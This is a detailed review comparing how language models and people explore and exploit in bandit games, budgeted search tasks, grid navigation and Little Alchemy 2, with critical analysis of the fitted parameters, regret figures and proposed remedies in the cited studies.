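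The exploitation rate doesn't distinguish useful exploration from poor choices, because it counts every choice other than the best-looking machine the same way. A person who gives up 5 points to test an unknown machine and a model that picks a machine already known to be worse both count as not exploiting, even though only the person's choice can reveal a better machine.

Zhang and colleagues refer to higher random exploration "(β)", but β is the inverse temperature, so a higher β means less randomness. In this game, people had a β of 0.44, and the three models that answered without reasoning had values between 0.21 and 0.27.

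### What thinking changed

Thinking raised the weight on uncertainty, φ, in every model that the researchers could test with and without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.36 to 1.10, almost the same as the human value of 1.08. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from −0.11 to 1.67 and DeepSeek-V3 from −0.22 to 2.55, both well above the human value. GPT-4o-mini rose only from −0.26 to 0.11. Thinking also made choices less random, though only slightly for o3-mini.

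Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more human-like in this game. It did move them in that direction, but several overshot. DeepSeek-R1 had a φ of 3.61, more than three times the human value, so it would almost always try an unplayed machine that looked 5 points worse. The comparison also depends on the formula. With the softmax rule, o3-mini on its low setting does slightly more directed exploration than people. But its weight on relative uncertainty is 0.07, half the human value of 0.14, with Gershman's probit rule, which predicted o3-mini's choices better.

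People varied much more in φ than repeated runs of a single model did. The estimated standard deviation was 0.85 for people and between 0.05 and 0.50 for the models. If the human values are roughly normal, about one person in ten prefers the more familiar machine, which the human average hides. A model near that average may resemble a typical person, but 300 of its games do not resemble the games of a group of people.

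More exploration did not improve results over ten rounds. When Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 thought aloud, their regret rose from about 11 to about 16. o3-mini had more regret at the high setting than at the low one. Trying both machines once adds 11.3 points of regret on average, because one of the two plays must go to the worse machine. Players with total regret near 11 must therefore have never tried the second machine in some games, presumably when the first had given a high reward.

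The three models that answered without reasoning showed little directed exploration, but two of them had no more regret than people. Their φ values alone therefore do not justify calling their play premature exploitation. The differences in regret are also small, and most are no larger than the regret from a single wrong choice.

The researchers later ran a 300-round version of the game without human players. It was long enough for extra exploration to be worthwhile, and models with stronger reasoning had regret close to UCB's.

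### Four drifting machines

Drifting payoffs give players a reason to keep checking the alternatives, which makes the four-machine task a better test of early commitment. The differences in regret over 300 rounds were large:

| Model | Regret with less thinking | Regret with more thinking | Chose the best-looking machine, less thinking | Chose the best-looking machine, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
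| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 | 2,473 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3,686 | 1,504 | 66% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 | 70% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,551 | 1,551 | 76% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 | 71% | 82% |

People had a regret of 1,509 and chose the best-looking machine 77 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash thinking aloud had a regret 5 points lower than people, and DeepSeek-R1 (1,532) and Gemini 2.5 Flash were within about 40 points of them. The standard errors were between 125 and 247 points, so these differences are too small to rank the four, although Zhang and colleagues write that people achieved the lowest regret. People did much better than every model that answered with little or no thinking, and also had lower regret than UCB (2,308).

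Those models did badly even though they chose the best-looking machine less often than people did, which would usually be read as more exploration. The fitted values suggest instead that the models stayed with a machine after it had stopped being the best.

In this game, φ was 0.88 for people and negative for every model, with or without thinking. When a player has ignored a machine for a long time, their uncertainty about it is about 7 points higher than for the machine they are playing. For people, the bonus for this uncertainty and the habit of repeating the last choice nearly cancel. With GPT-4o-mini's values, both favour staying with the current machine, and the ignored one has to look about 63 points better before the model is as likely to switch as to stay. Since the estimate for an ignored machine drifts back towards 50, the current machine's reward would have to be negative for this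 to happen. The required lead is 19 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and 15 for DeepSeek-R1.

In this task, β is a misleading measure of random exploration because it multiplies the whole total, including the large penalty on uncertain machines. Zhang and colleagues interpret the models' low β as a sign that they explored more randomly than people, but GPT-4o-mini's choices were easier to predict than people's. The formula gave the model's choices a typical probability of 94 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for people's. On four machines, the model predictably kept choosing the same machine.

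A model can have a negative φ without avoiding uncertainty. Fitting the same formula to UCB's choices gave −10, although UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty by design. That bonus depends on how often UCB has played a machine and hardly grows while the machine sits idle, so it doesn't account for old information going stale. The models may have made the same mistake. They were told about "uncertain rewards over time" but not that the averages would drift.

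The timing of exploitation supports this explanation. The models' exploitation rates varied widely over the game and typically peaked around round 50, as did UCB's, while people's rates stayed fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models and UCB committed to a machine early, as if payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only after much contrary evidence.

This is the strongest evidence of premature exploitation in the study. The models that answered without thinking stopped checking the alternatives while checking was still useful, and they lost roughly twice as much as people. More thinking reduced the gap in regret between models and people by about half for GPT-4o-mini and by at least four-fifths for the other models, even though φ stayed negative. It is unclear how a model can reach human-level regret with so little directed exploration, and 15 games per version is a small sample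 for answering that question.

### How fast exploration declines

The softmax rule describes a player's average tendencies over a whole game. To measure how quickly exploration declines, Zhang and colleagues used a model called QCARE, short for Quantal Choice with Adaptive Reduction of Exploration, which Ding, Feng and Rong published in 2025. In QCARE, the player gives each machine a score and chooses the highest:

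score = average payoff so far + ε / (n + 1)^α

Here n is the number of times the player has chosen the machine, and ε is a random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, drawn anew for each machine in each round. The exponent α determines how quickly this noise shrinks. If α is 0, the noise never shrinks. After 99 plays of a machine, its noise falls to a tenth of its original size if α is 0.5, and to a hundredth if α is 1.

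An α of 0.5 gives the best guarantee for long games with stable average rewards, because regret then grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Below 0.5, the player keeps making random choices after it has learned which machine is better. Above 0.5, the noise can vanish before the player discovers that the machine it favoured early on is worse, and regret may grow almost in proportion to the length of the game.

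Most models without thinking over-explored. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini were both close to 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash was at 0.29 with thinking off and 0.39 with thinking on, which was the closest to the optimum. Only o3-mini was above 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as settling too early on options that led at the start and not doing the directed exploration it needed.

That description of o3-mini conflicts with its φ in the two-machine game, which was higher than the human value on both settings. The conflict arises because QCARE has no bonus for uncertainty, only noise that fades. A player that deliberately tests each machine once or twice and then sticks with one has a high φ, because it went straight to the unknown machine, and a high α, because its noise disappeared at once. o3-mini may well have stopped exploring too soon for a long game, but one cannot tell from QCARE whether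 it lacked directed exploration.

The same distinction applies to GPT-4o-mini. It counts as an over-explorer under QCARE because its choices stay noisy, but the softmax rule shows that it avoids the machine about which it has less information. Telling it to explore less might reduce the noise but would not make it test unknown options. Zhang and colleagues give no QCARE value for people, so their QCARE results compare the models with a mathematical standard, not with human players.

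### Sampling temperature and one-machine runs

Raising a language model's sampling temperature makes its answers more varied by evening out the probabilities of the possible next words, but it may not make the model explore more. Zhang and colleagues tried low, default and high temperatures with three models that answer without reasoning and found no systematic change in the fitted values for either game. They ran these tests in March 2026, after DeepSeek-V3.2 had replaced the version used in the main experiment.

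*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under every condition and had to answer with a single letter, X or Y, so it could not write out any reasoning. In one version of the game, each option gave a reward 25 per cent of the time.

People in an earlier study split their choices evenly, on average, between two such options, and the models' average split was roughly even too. But at the lowest temperature, the models chose the same option at least 80 times out of 100 in 90 to 97 per cent of their games, favouring X in some games and Y in others. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3 per cent of the rounds that paid nothing, and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. The share of X choices had a spread of about 0.4 across the models' games, compared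 with 0.18 for people.

Raising the temperature mostly did not change this pattern. The clearest exception was Gemini-2.5 at the highest setting, when one option gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. It switched after about half of its losses, and this extra variety made it abandon a good option without helping it find a better one. It chose the better option only 65 per cent of the time and earned 50 rewards per game instead of 74.

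Wang and colleagues rightly call the models' behaviour rigid, but their experiment doesn't show that this rigidity reduced the models' rewards. With two equal options, a player loses nothing by staying with one. With unequal options and low temperatures, the models earned about 73 or 74 rewards out of a possible 75. They had an advantage in that game, though, because the better option was always X, the one they nearly always tried first. The important test would be a game in which the first choice is the worse one but is still rewarded often enough that the model stays with it.

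### Gathering evidence when no reward is at stake

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that separates the skill of gathering information from the temptation to collect reward. Players see four buttons, each of which lights up red or green when pressed. One button lights up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, and presses earn no reward. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to identify the biased button.

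Forty-six people played 100 games each and were right about 61 per cent of the time, roughly level with GPT-5 mini, one of the best models tested. The highest possible average was 67.8 per cent. Guiomar and colleagues divided the shortfall into losses from pressing uninformative buttons, which would remain even if the player interpreted the results perfectly, and losses from misinterpreting the results.

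| Player | Lost by pressing the wrong buttons | Lost by misinterpreting the results |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People gathered evidence almost perfectly but made mistakes interpreting it, while the reasoning models did the reverse. In all 36 combinations of model and setting tested, the model gathered evidence less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in 35. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misinterpretation by 10.9 percentage points of success, but their losses from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain the poor choices, since the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning when choosing which button to press than when giving its final answer.

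The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the available button that seems most likely to be the biased one, which looks like exploiting a favourite. This result therefore does not confirm that models explore too little. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, so its presses were too scattered. With extended reasoning, it concentrated on the likelier candidates, though still less than it should have.

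The experiment therefore supports the broader claim that models from 2025 were worse than people at choosing what to find out next. Their error in this game was not early commitment, although some of the weaker models tended to repeat their last press. In one game that the researchers examined closely, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning kept favouring its first candidate after the evidence had shifted towards another button, while the same model with more reasoning switched candidates.

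### A model trained on human choices

Training language models on human decisions might make them explore more like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried this with Centaur. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, including the Horizon Task. They trained the model to predict only the people's choices, not the instructions.

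Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than specialised psychological formulas in almost every experiment. Binz and colleagues also let it play the Horizon Task by itself, feeding its own choices and their results back into the prompt. Its average payoff was 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. Its information bonuses covered a similar range to people's, so by this test it explored much as people do.

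Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, came to a different conclusion with the same task. They agreed that Centaur predicts human choices well. But when it played on its own, it did not show the difference between short and long games that people show. Its share of correct choices also did not rise over the long games the way people's does when they move from exploring to exploiting.

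Both results could be right, because the two groups measured different things. A player who gives unfamiliar machines the same bonus in every game can match the human averages for payoff and bonus without responding to the horizon. But people's response to the horizon is the main finding of the original task, so its absence is a serious failure in a model meant to stand in for them. Namazova and colleagues simulated only 31 participants, one for each person in the data they used.

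A model can predict human choices well and still play poorly, because most human choices repeat the previous one. A model that always predicts a repeat will usually be right about a person, and since the prompt contains that person's real choices, the model predicts the new option after each switch. When the model plays alone, the prompt contains only its own choices, so no human switch interrupts the repetition. Namazova and colleagues demonstrated this with two machines that paid out 80 and 20 per cent of the time and swapped rates after 50 rounds. In some runs Centaur kept choosing the initially better machine to the end, long after the swap, while Llama 3.1 70B without the extra training adapted better.

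Centaur did no better in the button game of Guiomar and colleagues, where it also had to make its own choices. It performed near chance, about as well as comparable Llama models that had not learned from human data.

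## Early commitment measured against simple algorithms

Four studies measure early commitment more directly than the experiments borrowed from psychology. They check whether a model ever goes back to the best option, or looks beyond the first good one it finds. Three compare models with simple algorithms, and the fourth uses a rule for detecting wasted moves. Because none of them tested people, they can show that a model explores worse than a simple algorithm, but not that it explores worse than a person.

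### Abandoning the best arm

The oldest of the four, *Can large language models explore in-context?*, tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main task, the model pressed one of five buttons 100 times. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time, and each of the other four did so 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was slow and expensive, so the researchers ran only ten games with each of its prompts. Ten games were too few to distinguish good players from bad ones by total reward, so the researchers measured two kinds of failure instead.

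A suffix failure is a game in which the player never chooses the best arm after a given round, here the halfway point. Such a player learns nothing more about that arm, so a longer game is unlikely to help. In a uniform-like failure, the player keeps choosing all the arms almost equally often. The score for this is the share of rounds spent on the least-chosen arm, multiplied by the number of arms. A score of 1 means the choices were perfectly even, and 0 means the player left at least one arm untried.

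| Player | Games without the best arm in the second half | Evenness of choices | Rounds on the arm with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

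The basic prompt described the buttons neutrally, listed every past press with its result, and asked for the next choice without any reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm about as often as the greedy algorithm did. But it chose the arm with the highest average so far in barely half of the rounds, which means that much of its play was not strictly exploitation. It tended to choose the same arm for several rounds in a row, so perseveration may explain part of the lock-in. Suffix failures can't identify the cause because they only measure how often a player gets stuck.

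In another version, GPT-4 gave a probability for each button, and a program used those probabilities to pick one at random. The suffix failures disappeared, but GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly.

Only one combination of model and prompt avoided both failures. The model was GPT-4 at a sampling temperature of zero. The prompt included a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, gave the number of presses and average payout for each button instead of the raw list, and included an instruction to reason step by step, repeated at the end. In a further 40 games of 200 rounds each, this combination abandoned the best button 3 per cent of the time. With the raw list restored, the figure rose to 12 per cent.

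Even this prompt earned less than the greedy algorithm over 200 rounds. On a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse arm and 1 means always choosing the best, its median reward was 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the greedy algorithm and 0.70 for UCB. The researchers called it a success because it kept returning to the best arm, which should increase its reward in longer games.

Another test gave models and algorithms the same 30-round histories and asked for one choice, to see whether early commitment shows up in single decisions. This did not work well, because the UCB algorithm picked the least-tried arm 46 per cent of the time after histories of random play but only 9 per cent after histories of its own play. A single choice can look cautious or adventurous depending on what came before, so a fair test has to follow whole games.

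### Searching for the best value on a fixed budget

*Failing to Explore*, from January 2026, tested models on search problems. Each model had a fixed number of queries, and its score was the best value it found. In a bandit task, a player who tries a poor arm loses reward, but here a poor result only uses up a query, so staying close to an early find is harder to justify.

Each of the three tasks contains a trap that the model is likely to meet early:

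- **Hidden function.** The model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven ordinary hills, up to 5 high, and one very narrow peak that is 20 high.
- **Tree.** The model moves outwards from the root of a branching diagram, and learns the value of each node it queries. Trap branches start at 2 and soon level off, reaching only about 16 after some 40 nodes. Good branches start at 1 but reach 45 after 12 nodes.
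- **Logical constraints.** The model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which holds only when four particular variables all have the right values.

The second node of a branch in the tree reveals whether the branch is a trap. A good branch rises from 1 to 5 at that node, while a trap branch rises only from 2 to 3. The prompt states that neighbouring values never differ by more than 4, so a model that reaches the second node of a good branch can tell that no branch could climb faster. Yet Qwen2.5-7B usually stayed on whichever branch it entered until the end.

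In the third task, adjusting one variable at a time helps with the other 40 conditions but usually gives no information about the repeated condition. A random setting of all the variables meets the repeated condition one time in 16, so 24 random attempts have about a 79 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. Qwen2.5-7B mostly changed only a few variables between attempts.

The researchers wrote a short algorithm for each task. The one for the hidden function uses 80 per cent of its queries on random points across the range and the rest near the best point so far. The one for the tree picks nodes at random but favours those whose parent had a high value. The one for the constraints tries random settings for half of its queries, then changes one variable at a time. The table gives average scores with 48 queries, as a share of the highest possible value.

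| Player | Hidden function | Tree | Logical constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

More reasoning did not help GPT-5 mini, although it greatly reduced the models' regret in Zhang and colleagues' four-machine game. The researchers ran the full GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, so the best models of 2025 may have been able to do better than the table shows. The comparison may also favour the algorithms, because the people who wrote them also designed the traps.

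In one game with the hidden function, Qwen2.5-7B used its first six queries to explore different parts of the range. It clustered the remaining 42 around ordinary hills and never found the narrow peak at 1.3. That peak rises above the tallest ordinary hill over only about a fortieth of the range, but 48 evenly spaced queries would have been about 0.2 apart, and at least one would have landed in that part. The prompt had warned that the function might have many local maxima. A model can locate the top of a smooth hill in a handful of queries, so it had almost nothing to gain from most of the later ones, which makes this premature exploitation on nearly any assumption about what the model believed.

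Models that commit early should gain little from additional queries. In tests over a range of query budgets, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini both improved more slowly than the algorithms. The full GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the hidden function with 36 queries and 0.72 with 48. That drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra queries helped.

### Restarts and summaries

The first of the two remedies tested splits the query budget among several independent attempts and keeps the best result. This usually helped, although in principle it cannot beat an ideal single attempt, which could include all the same queries. With 48 queries, three attempts of 16 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the hidden function from 0.33 to 0.74, and four attempts of 12 raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94.

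Restarting helps when a model gains little from a longer attempt. If q(x) is the chance of success with budget x, splitting the budget into p attempts pays off when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time with 12 queries and 30 per cent with 48. If it makes four separate attempts with 12 queries each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. Each attempt starts without the history of the others, so a poor early choice affects only a quarter of the queries.

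The attempts must still be long enough to reach a good solution. Dividing 36 queries on the tree among four attempts left nine for each, but a good branch is 12 nodes deep. The highest reachable score was about 0.73, and most models scored between 0.65 and 0.71, often no better than with a single attempt. GPT-5's score on the logical constraints also fell slightly with three or four attempts.

The second remedy periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B's best scores rose to 0.62 on the hidden function, 0.82 on the tree and 0.66 on the constraints, all still below the algorithms' scores. The researchers suspected that a long history misleads the model into committing early. But the summary for the hidden function also listed the unexplored gaps and prompted the model to consider whether it was stuck near a local maximum. The improvement may have come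 from this advice as much as from the shorter history.

### Locking on to one partner

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, from July 2026, applies the bandit task to teams of agents. An agent hands each of 50 simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers and learns whether the answer was right. Peer A answers correctly 60 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent. The researchers ran 30 games each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

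In most of its games, UCB gave peer A more than half of the questions. In the models' games, peer A usually received either nearly all of the questions or hardly any, because the agents committed to one peer so early.

The prompt was similar to the one that had worked for GPT-4 in 2024. It included the number of questions and the success rate for each peer, an instruction to reason carefully, and a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored. GPT-4 and GPT-5 still committed early to one peer, so the earlier success doesn't reliably carry over to a different task, even one with fewer options.

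With peers this similar, an agent that gives every question to peer B loses only five correct answers on average, and even a careful player can't be sure after 50 questions which peer is better. When the gap was larger, with peer A right only 10 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B still gave peer A nearly all the questions in many games. Bad luck in the first few rounds can hardly explain such a serious failure. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it also often settled almost completely on one peer.

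A follow-up used peers that succeeded 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and counted a game as locked in on the worse peer if the agent chose that peer in most of the last ten rounds. Qwen2.5-7B locked in on the worse peer in 50 per cent of games with the ordinary prompt and in 23 per cent when the prompt included the UCB formula. When a program handled the exploration by calculating the UCB scores, and the model only had to choose the peer with the higher score, the rate fell to zero and the model's regret was about the same as UCB's.

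The experiments also included larger groups. In one, ten agents held different documents, and the agent with the useful document changed from question to question, so it made no sense to keep asking the same peer. Agents that chose for themselves still concentrated on one peer and had higher regret than agents that picked peers at random. In a group of four different models working on difficult science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions.

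### Why average scores hide lock-in

Suppose an agent gives all 50 questions to peer A in half of its games and all 50 to peer B in the other half. On average, it chooses peer A 25 times per game and gets 55 per cent of the answers right. An agent that alternates between the peers within every game has the same averages, even though it never stops exploring and the first agent stops almost at once. The difference is visible only in a chart of the individual games.

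Short games hide the damage in another way. If an agent is stuck on an inferior arm in a share f of its games, and that arm pays Δ less per round than the best one, its average regret after T rounds is about

f × Δ × T

In the five-button task, Δ is 0.2. An agent that gets stuck in half of its games and plays perfectly in the rest has an average regret of 10 after 100 rounds and 20 after 200. UCB's median rewards in the same task correspond to a regret of about 9 after 100 rounds and 12 after 200. The two are nearly level at 100 rounds because UCB loses reward to exploration in every game, while the other agent loses none in the games it plays perfectly. After that, UCB needs little exploration, but the other agent keeps losing reward at the same rate in the games where it is stuck.

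GPT-4's results with the basic prompt followed this pattern. After 100 rounds, its median reward was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for UCB, although it had abandoned the best arm in half of its games. When the researchers extended the game to 500 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in more than 60 per cent of 20 games and earned far less than UCB. A median is especially unreliable when results have two peaks, because one or two games can move it from one peak to the other.

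The scores for the hidden function require the same caution, because an average may not be close to the score from any single game. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 0.33. The tallest ordinary hill is worth about 0.24 and the narrow peak is worth 1, so a model would get that average if it found the narrow peak in one game out of eight and the tallest ordinary hill in the others.

### Telling exploration errors from exploitation errors

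A low score can mean that an agent failed to find something useful or that it failed to use what it had found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these failures by calculating the most an agent could have earned from what it had discovered. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines each move instead.

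In the game, an agent moves one cell at a time around a grid it cannot see in full. It learns which neighbouring cells are open and whether its own cell contains a task. Some tasks can be completed only after others, so the agent may have to come back to a task it found earlier. The game ends when the agent completes the goal task or runs out of moves. Tasks have random names such as D7UX, so the agent cannot guess their order from general knowledge.

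Exploration here means going to cells that the agent hasn't visited, and exploitation means returning to a known task that is ready, with all its prerequisites complete. Before each move, the metric sorts the situation into one of four cases:

| Situation | Useful destinations | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited cells | Explore |
| The goal task is ready | The goal task | Exploit |
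| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain | The ready tasks | Exploit |
| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain | Both | Either |

Entering a new cell or completing a task never counts as an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination.

This test is too lenient when there are several destinations. If one lies at each end of a corridor, every step brings the agent closer to one of them, and it could pace back and forth forever without an error. Park and colleagues therefore also keep a "stale score" for the agent's path since it last entered a new cell or completed a task:

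S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops in the path, e counts every passage between the same two cells beyond the second, and n counts every visit to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several destinations, a move that raises S is an error. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of an explored corridor can go up, back to the middle, and down without error. The fourth move brings it to the middle for the third time, which raises S to 1 and is therefore an error. Every further step of pacing is also an error.

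Park and colleagues count an error as an exploration error if the agent had to explore, as an exploitation error if it had to exploit, and as both if it could do either. They then divide each total by the number of moves where that kind of action was required or allowed.

The metric can be computed without access to the model's reasoning and without assuming a single best route. But it doesn't measure premature exploitation directly. When a task is ready and unvisited cells remain, the agent can head for either without being charged an error, even if the other choice would have been much better. An exploration error means that the agent moved through cells it had already visited when it should have been making progress. It may have done so because it committed too early or because it lost track of where it had been.

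Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including several from early 2026. Models with fewer exploration errors completed the goal much more often. On a logarithmic scale, exploration error accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), and exploitation error for less than 1 per cent. The game's design explains part of this. An agent that never finds the necessary tasks must fail, and it may make few exploitation errors because it has little to exploit.

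Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed the goal in every game, but Gemini 3.1 Pro explored more during the second half of its games. When two routes to a known task were equally long, it tended to go through unvisited cells, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept to cells it had already visited. Since both models always completed the goal, a preference for visited cells is not by itself premature commitment.

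Weaker models improved considerably when a program kept a list of visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and ready tasks and added it to every prompt, even though all of this information was already in the history. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, went from 17 successes in 27 games to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 14 to 24. Both models made fewer errors of both kinds. According to the project page for *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, a one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration also raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63 to 80 per cent.

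Meaningful task names affected the same two models differently. In a smaller test with 20 games per condition, Park and colleagues replaced the random codes with steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nine games, up from three, and made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in five games either way, but with the familiar names it searched less well (its exploration error rose from 0.18 to 0.24) and used what it had found more efficiently (its exploitation error fell from 0.09 to 0.02).

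## People and language models in open-ended discovery tasks

A bandit player knows from the start which machines there are, but someone looking for a new recipe or the cause of a fault must think of things to try as well as choose among them. Researchers have compared people with language models in several games that require both, and the results depend heavily on the model. Some models from 2024 and 2025 did much worse than people, while others did as well or better.

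Poor results in these games can come from poor exploration, from reasoning errors such as misreading the evidence or failing to foresee where a step leads, or from losing track of what has already been tried. These failures are easy to confuse. A player who repeats a failed combination may have forgotten that it failed, or may never have looked for another one.

### Combining elements in Little Alchemy 2

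*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. Water and fire make steam, for example, which the player can then combine with other elements. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, but only 3,452, about one in 75, produce anything. A pair always gives the same result, so there is no reason to retry a failed one.

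The human data came from 29,493 people. The models were two from OpenAI released in 2024 (GPT-4o and o1), two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the thinking model DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt contained the rules, the elements found so far and the record of earlier attempts. People found 42 elements on average, while GPT-4o found 35 and o1 found 177. The Llama models also found fewer than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average.

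The size of o1's lead is hard to interpret. People made about 159 attempts each, and o1 could hardly have found 177 elements in that many, so it almost certainly made more attempts than the average person. Little Alchemy 2 is also a commercial game with recipe lists online, so o1 may have learned some recipes in training.

GPT-4o kept returning to pairs it had already tried, even though the prompt listed their results. At higher sampling temperatures, the models repeated fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried failed too. Pan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a longer prompt that told it to check past attempts, reason step by step and look for more varied combinations. With this prompt, it averaged 43 elements, about the same as people. The improvement was not statistically significant, so the researchers conclude that the prompt didn't help, but with so few runs the test could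 easily have missed a real effect.

### Empowerment

When so few pairs work, a player who combines elements at random soon gets stuck. A good player has to judge which new elements will be useful later. Pan and colleagues put a number on this, called empowerment, which is higher the more new elements a choice is likely to lead to. The empowerment of combining elements A and B is

E(A + B) = P(A and B combine) × Σ P(the result is i) × E(i)

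where the sum runs over all elements i, and E(i) reflects how much can be made from element i. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. If E(i) were simply this count, a pair with a one-in-ten chance of making a human would have an empowerment of 8.3, while a pair certain to make an alien would have an empowerment of 1. The long shot is therefore the better choice. The researchers took their initial values from a neural network built for an earlier study of the game, then raised an element's value after each success and lowered it after each failure.

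They measured uncertainty separately, with a formula much like the UCB bonus:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

T is the total number of attempts and t is the number of times the player has used the element. When T is 100, U is about 2.1 for an element the player has never used and about 0.5 for one used 20 times.

People's choices in Little Alchemy 2 followed both quantities. GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly followed uncertainty. They tended to pick an element because they had rarely used it, whether or not it was likely to lead to new elements, so they chose poorly among the neglected options. In Zhang and colleagues' bandit games, by contrast, models that answered without reasoning tended to avoid the less familiar machine.

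Pan and colleagues attribute o1's success to its training to reason before answering. They examined DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning because it is visible. At attempt 200 of one run, when it had 48 elements, DeepSeek-R1 went through dozens of pairs, ruling out those that had already failed and those that needed an element it didn't have. It then tried city and water as a possible way to make a port or harbour, but the pair failed.

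This example fits DeepSeek-R1's overall record. It repeated old pairs less often than the models without extended reasoning, but its new pairs failed more often than people's or o1's. Reasoning helped it keep track of what it had tried more than it helped it judge what was worth trying. GPT-4o tried unfamiliar elements readily enough, so the gap between it and people in this game seems to come mainly from differences in memory and foresight.

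### Whether the models "think too fast"

The phrase in the title comes mainly from an analysis of the larger Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before, and produces the next word only after the last layer. Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few active features. For each layer, they looked for the features that best matched the uncertainty of the available elements, their empowerment, and the model's eventual choice.

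The match was strongest at layer 2 for uncertainty, layer 1 for the choice and layer 72 for empowerment. When the researchers switched off the uncertainty features, the model found significantly fewer elements, so it was evidently using them. Pan and colleagues infer that the model commits to a choice based on uncertainty before it has worked out empowerment.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Llama 3.1 70B runs all 80 of its layers before it names an element, so information that appears at layer 72 can still affect the answer. A match between layer 1 and the choice doesn't show that the model has decided by that layer, because something simple in the prompt, such as how often an element appears in the history, could predict the choice without causing it. The researchers acknowledge that the cause of "thinking too fast" is still unclear.

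The evidence better supports the phrase in its ordinary sense, that the weaker models reasoned too little before they answered. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort each sentence of the written reasoning of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 into one of seven kinds, such as checking the inventory, analysing past attempts or predicting a result. GPT-4o's reasoning was shorter and less detailed, while DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly returned to past attempts and possible combinations. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that longer reasoning caused DeepSeek-R1 to play better.

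### Free choice of goals in a potion game

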